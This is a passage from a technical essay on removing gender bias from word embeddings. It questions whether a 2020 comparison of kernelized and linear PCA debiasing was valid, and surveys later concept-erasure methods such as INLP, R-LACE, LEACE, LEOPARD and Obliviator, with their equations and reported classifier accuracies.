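The comparison also needs kernels that differ meaningfully from an ordinary inner product, and most of those tested may not. The RBF kernel is nearly linear when $\gamma$ is small, so how much it differs depends on the $\gamma$ used. The following calculation is not in the 2020 paper. For vectors of length 1, with $s=w\cdot z$, the kernel is proportional to $1+2\gamma s+2\gamma^2s^2+\cdots$, so the quadratic term is $\gamma s$ times the linear term. For two fairly similar words, with $s=0.5$, this ratio is 0.17% if $\gamma=1/300$ and 50% if $\gamma=1$.

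Vargas and Cotterell do not report their $\gamma$, but a value as small as 1/300 is plausible. Scikit-learn's *KernelPCA*, a standard Python implementation, sets $\gamma$ by default to 1 divided by the number of features, which is 1/300 for these vectors. However, Vargas and Cotterell cite scikit-learn only for the support vector machine, and say they set the kernels by the default strategies that Schölkopf and colleagues suggested.

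The scores also suggest that the kernels were nearly linear. The RBF and sigmoid effect sizes never differ by more than 0.002, and most of the polynomial scores match them to about the third decimal place. Such close agreement is expected of nearly linear kernels but unlikely for strongly nonlinear ones. However, on the word2vec maths–arts contrast, the RBF and sigmoid scores both differ from the linear score by more than 0.2.

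To see why, let $z'$ and $w'$ be the vectors after linear debiasing. When $\gamma$ is small, the corrected RBF kernel is approximately proportional to $1+2\gamma\,z'\cdot w'$. The constant 1 drops out when the method finds and removes bias directions, but it remains in the corrected cosine similarity, which becomes

$$\frac{1+2\gamma\,z'\cdot w'}{\sqrt{(1+2\gamma\|z'\|^2)(1+2\gamma\|w'\|^2)}}\approx 1-\gamma\,\|z'-w'\|^2 .$$

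In linear PCA, the similarity of two debiased words depends on the angle between their vectors, whereas in this formula it depends on the distance between them. The sigmoid and polynomial kernels lead to the same formula if their constant $c_0$ is positive (scikit-learn's default is 1), except that the squared distance is multiplied by a different factor, which cancels in the WEAT effect size. All of these kernels should therefore get nearly the same WEAT score, which can differ from linear PCA's even though the kernels and linear PCA all remove the same directions. If this is what happened, most of the experiment compared linear debiasing with itself under a different similarity measure.

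The best evidence against this explanation is a grid search in which Vargas and Cotterell found that varying the kernel settings had little effect on performance. If they tried values of $\gamma$ near 1, this result would show that a strongly nonlinear RBF kernel does not help either. But they do not report the range they tried, and varying $\gamma$ only among small values would have had little effect whether or not the bias was linear.

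The Laplace kernel stays nonlinear however small $\gamma$ is, and it usually did worse than linear PCA. This is some evidence for the linear hypothesis, but a few gendered pairs may also be too little data to locate a curved pattern in the kernel's feature space, even if one exists. That space has infinitely many dimensions, and the kernel method can find at most one bias direction per pair.

### Other choices changed the scores more than the kernel did

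Vargas and Cotterell also do not report how many components they removed. Kresin and colleagues found that WEAT scores can rise or fall as PCA debiasing removes more components, though removing any single component changes them little. Without this number, it is hard to tell whether the linear method performed at its best or whether both methods removed the same number of components.

Other choices within linear debiasing clearly mattered. Vargas and Cotterell ran both their main linear method, which neutralizes every word, and the original 2016 procedure, which includes an equalize step. On word2vec, the main method scored −0.540 for maths–arts and 0.288 for science–arts, while the 2016 procedure scored −1.173 and −0.509. Switching from the linear to the RBF kernel changed the main method's scores by only 0.215 and 0.017. They took the 2016 procedure's scores as a sign that equalizing brings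 no improvement, which is fair, since both were further from zero. But the results also show that WEAT scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to linearity.

The classifier test has a similar problem. Gonen and Goldberg measured 88.88% accuracy after hard debiasing of word2vec, whereas Vargas and Cotterell measured 70.2% after their linear version. Accuracy before debiasing was almost the same in both studies. The two linear methods therefore differ by nearly 19 points, more than ten times the difference between the linear and RBF kernels. Neutralizing every word, removing more components or tuning the classifier differently could each have contributed to the 19-point gap.

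A stronger test would be to plant a curved bias of known shape in a real embedding and check that the kernel method removes it when the linear method cannot. Vargas and Cotterell illustrate nonlinear removal on a two-dimensional toy example but do not report this check on word vectors. Other researchers could build on their published code to run it, using values of $\gamma$ large enough to make the kernels clearly nonlinear.

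## Can gender still be recovered after linear erasure?

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender, often with more than 90% accuracy, from vectors on which a linear classifier does little better than chance. Since 2020, researchers have built methods that defend against nonlinear classifiers, but most of these remove a lot of other information too.

### A target that can be checked

Hard debiasing removes the direction along which a few word pairs vary most, and its users must test separately whether any bias remains. Later methods start from a large set of words labelled male or female and aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the label from the edited vectors better than a constant guess. Editing vectors so that classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them is called concept erasure.

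Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that vectors are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector, or equivalently when the vectors have zero covariance with the labels. One half of the proof is short. Let $z$ be the label and $\mu$ the shared mean. For any weights $\theta$ and $b$ and any convex loss $\ell$, such as the one logistic regression uses, Jensen's inequality gives

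$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta\cdot x+b,\,z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]+b,\,z)=\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(\theta\cdot\mu+b,\,z).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every word the same score, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant one.

This result concerns loss, and a linear classifier can still have high accuracy when male and female words have the same mean. Suppose all male words lie at 0 on a line, while 90% of female words lie at −1 and the rest at 9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 correctly classifies 95% of a vocabulary split evenly between male and female words.

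Removing the top PCA direction does not guarantee that the male and female means become equal, because PCA doesn't use the gender labels. If $d$ is the difference between the two means and hard debiasing removes the unit vector $b$, a gap of $d-(d\cdot b)\,b$ remains, which is zero only if $b$ is parallel to $d$. They are unlikely to be parallel, because $b$ is computed from ten pairs of explicitly gendered words, while $d$ is computed from thousands of words that only lean male or female.

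### INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the methods differ. Male-leaning words average (0.5, 0.5) and female-leaning words average (−0.5, −0.5), so the difference in means is $d=(1,1)$. Across all words, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. If the defining pairs differ only in the first coordinate, hard debiasing removes that coordinate, but the group means still differ by 1 in the second.

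Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats. Starting from $P_0=I$, each round finds the weights that best predict the label from $P_ix$, scales them to a vector $u_i$ of length 1 and sets

$$P_{i+1}=P_i-P_iu_iu_i^\top .$$

In the example, a least-squares classifier gives the noisier second coordinate less weight and uses the direction (4, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves about half of the gap between the means, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the whole plane.

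R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) instead chooses the projection that makes the best linear classifier do as badly as possible. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, wrote this as a minimax game,

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{P}\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big),$$

where $P$ ranges over orthogonal projections that remove $k$ dimensions. For squared error they proved that removing one direction is enough, namely the covariance between vectors and labels. In the example this is (1, 1), and removing it closes the gap in one step. Classification has no such formula, so R-LACE relaxes the set of projections to a convex one and alternates gradient steps for the classifier and the projection.

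LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced, needs no training loop. Let $W$ be the matrix that whitens the data, meaning that it makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, and let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the whitened covariances between vectors and labels. LEACE subtracts $W^{-1}UU^\top W(x-\mathbb{E}x)$ from each vector. With two genders and overall covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this becomes

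$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}x)}{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d .$$

The edit moves words only along $d$, and whitening determines how far each one moves. In the example, LEACE closes the gap with an average squared change of 1.6 per word, compared with 2.5 for the orthogonal projection that removes (1, 1).

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP and R-LACE on GloVe vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier predicted the words' gender labels perfectly. After R-LACE removed a single direction, the classifier's accuracy fell to almost 50%, whereas INLP had not reduced it to chance after removing 20 directions. The WEAT score for career and family words fell from 1.69 to 0.78 with R-LACE and to 1.15 with one round of INLP.

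PCA on the ten word pairs left that score at 1.69, and removing up to ten components barely affected the classifier. This is hard to reconcile with Vargas and Cotterell's results on GloVe, where linear PCA reduced the career–family score from 1.749 to 1.160 and classifier accuracy from 97.8% to 75.7%. The centring problem that affects PCA on difference vectors may explain the discrepancy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe using such vectors, and their list of pairs always puts the female word first, so centring in standard PCA would have subtracted roughly the gender direction before finding the components. If that happened, their comparison understates what hard debiasing can do, though the method would still lack a guarantee.

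"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also used BERT, a language model that can represent a whole text as a vector, on Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 directions to erase gender to a similar degree, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%.

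### Is there one gender subspace in a language model?

Ravfogel and colleagues restated the linear subspace hypothesis as the claim that some linear subspace fully contains the gender information in a set of vectors. This is stricter than saying gender "may be represented" as a subspace, because it requires that no gender information lie outside the subspace.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) turns this requirement into two measurements. Retention is a classifier's accuracy when it is given only the part of each vector inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy when it is given only the part outside. A subspace contains gender if retention matches the accuracy on full vectors and leakage is no better than guessing the majority class. The paper uses separate data to find the subspace, train the classifiers and test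 them.

On BERT vectors for Bias in Bios, LEACE and a subspace built from the weights of a logistic regression both had the best possible retention. LEACE's leakage was close to chance, but the logistic regression's was high, so BERT encodes gender redundantly. Being able to read gender from a direction is therefore poor evidence that gender lies only in that direction. The dominant first component of the ten word pairs is also poor evidence for this, since its share of the variance measures neither retention nor leakage.

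LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to compute the edit, because a new sample will have slightly different means. Using a further-trained version of BERT, Naowarat and colleagues found that some gender information could still be recovered from unseen data. They also found that the profession subspace overlaps with gender. A classifier could partly predict gender from that subspace alone, and removing the subspace with LEACE made gender harder to predict from the rest. All their classifiers were linear, so these results do not show whether a nonlinear classifier could recover gender.

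### What nonlinear classifiers recover

Linear erasure can equalize the average embeddings of male-leaning and female-leaning words while leaving their distributions different. For example, male-leaning words might form clusters around sport and warfare, and female-leaning words around dance and fashion. If these clusters remain intact after erasure, a curved boundary can still separate the two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, after R-LACE, both an RBF support vector machine and a small neural network still predicted the gender of GloVe words with over 90% accuracy.

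*Kernelized Concept Erasure*, whose team included both Vargas and Cotterell, tried to close this gap by running the R-LACE game in a kernel's feature space. The team said they did not build on kernelized PCA because the 2020 study had found no improvement over the linear method, and because Gonen and Goldberg had cast doubt on the underlying method. They wanted a more principled way to find the subspace.

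They labelled the 7,500 GloVe words furthest towards each end of the he − she direction. For each kernel, they approximated the feature space with 1,024 coordinates and removed one direction from it. They then trained a neural network to produce ordinary 300-number vectors whose features matched those left after the removal. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy afterwards.

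| Kernel used to neutralize | Same kernel and settings | Linear | RBF | Polynomial | Laplace | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 96% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 96% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 59% | 96% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 65% | 93% | 98% | 89% | 97% |

Erasing gender with each nonlinear kernel gave some protection against a classifier with identical settings, but almost none against other nonlinear classifiers, even those using the same type of kernel with different settings. Averaging several kernels did not help. The team had hypothesised that some feature space would contain all the gender information, but they found none.

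Even the protection against matching classifiers weakened as the kernels became more nonlinear. For RBF, the matching classifier's accuracy rose from 49% at $\gamma=0.1$ to 68% at 0.15 and 89% at 0.2. The RBF classifier in the other columns used $\gamma=0.3$, a larger value than any used for neutralizing. Nobody tested an RBF classifier with $\gamma=0.1$ on linearly neutralized vectors, and it might have failed to recover gender there too. The table therefore does not show that nonlinear neutralization protected better than linear, even against a classifier with the same kernel.

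The team were surprised that a sigmoid classifier never did better than 49%, but the settings probably explain it. With $\gamma=0.01$ and vectors of length about 1, the input to tanh is at most about 0.01, where tanh is almost exactly linear, so the sigmoid classifier was in effect another linear one.

Approximate pre-images complicate part of the finding. Inside the feature space, a linear classifier's accuracy after erasure was 50.59%, against 50.58% for guessing the majority class. The matching classifiers' higher accuracies in the table therefore came from the network's mapping of the features back to word vectors. The network's average reconstruction error was only 1.8%, but an error that small can still leave the gender label recoverable, especially since the network adds a correction to the original vector. This mapping may also cause some of the failure to protect against other kernels.

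Gender can still be recovered after linear erasure without this step, as it was in the R-LACE experiment, which used a plain projection. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that theory also predicts kernel erasure will fail against other classifiers, because it is still linear removal in its own feature space.

### Why the association scores looked the same

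The WEAT score for science and arts words fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, and linear neutralization scored 0.74. Word similarity scores on SimLex-999 ranged from 0.387 to 0.396, compared with 0.400 originally.

These equal scores are compatible with 97% recovery because WEAT measures projections on a fixed direction, so it mainly detects linear information. Every kernel removed most of the linear information, as the table's linear column shows, but little of the nonlinear information.

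Linear and nonlinear debiasing also scored alike in the 2020 result. The 2022 recovery tests suggest that this was because both missed much of the nonlinear gender information, not because the bias was linear.

The 2020 classifiers had reached only 70% to 76% on most debiased vectors. The later ones trained on 7,350 words instead of 1,000, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies took their labels from the he − she direction, so they tested whether a classifier can recover a word's original position along it.

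### Erasing gender from nonlinear classifiers

To stop every classifier, an erasure method must make the edited vectors statistically independent of gender, so that the male and female distributions match in full. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursued this with a linear projection, citing the linear subspace hypothesis as their starting point. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups,

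$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x,x'$ are projected male words, $y,y'$ are projected female words and $k$ is a Gaussian kernel. This quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The version that worked best applies a form of LEACE first.

On GloVe, keeping 125 of the 300 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%. The correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. A linear subspace can therefore hold nearly all the gender information that these classifiers could find, but this one had 175 dimensions, whereas removing one dimension was enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender. On BERT vectors for Bias in Bios, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced gender accuracy to 55.9% and profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%.

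Akbari and colleagues' nonlinear method, Obliviator, trains a series of small neural networks to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the squared size of the covariance between features of the edited vectors and features of the labels. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. Unlike the method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Obliviator requires that gender stay hidden even after a further nonlinear transformation of the edited vectors.

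Akbari and colleagues also used a tougher test, reporting the highest accuracy reached by any of three neural networks and seven support vector machines. Obliviator reduced gender accuracy on Bias in Bios to about chance, while the best of the older methods they tried left it 8 percentage points above chance on BERT, or 14 points after BERT had been trained further to predict professions. In one trial of a simpler method, a support vector machine still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy from vectors on which neural networks did no better than chance. LEOPARD was tested only with neural networks, so its results may overstate how much gender it removed.

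Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost with a network that encodes each vector $x$ as $e(x)$ and then reconstructs it from $e(x)$ and the gender label $c$. Training minimises

$$\|x-d(e(x),c)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),c),$$

where $d$ is the decoder. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoding has no need to store it. Simai and colleagues proved that if reconstruction is perfect and the encoding is independent of gender, no classifier can recover gender and everything else survives.

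The proof assumes that gender is independent of the other information in the vectors. This is not true of biographies, because some professions are mostly female. In simulations, small departures from this assumption did little harm. Training may also not reach the two ideal conditions, so the evidence that the method works on real vectors is still empirical.

The table compares the methods on BERT vectors for Bias in Bios. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, and the studies used different classifiers.

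| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The loss in profession accuracy also depends on the language model. On vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 76% with gender accuracy at 57%. Obliviator also lost little profession accuracy on that model when given profession labels. Akbari and colleagues concluded that the loss reflects how a particular model encodes gender and profession, and need not come from a real-world link between them.

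Simai and colleagues' nonlinear encoder kept roughly 8 points more profession accuracy than LEOPARD's linear projection at about the same gender accuracy. LEOPARD also did worse in Simai and colleagues' own comparison. In 2020, a nonlinear method brought no consistent gain over a linear one, but the best nonlinear method does better on these newer tests, which measure both what classifiers can recover and what the edit destroys.
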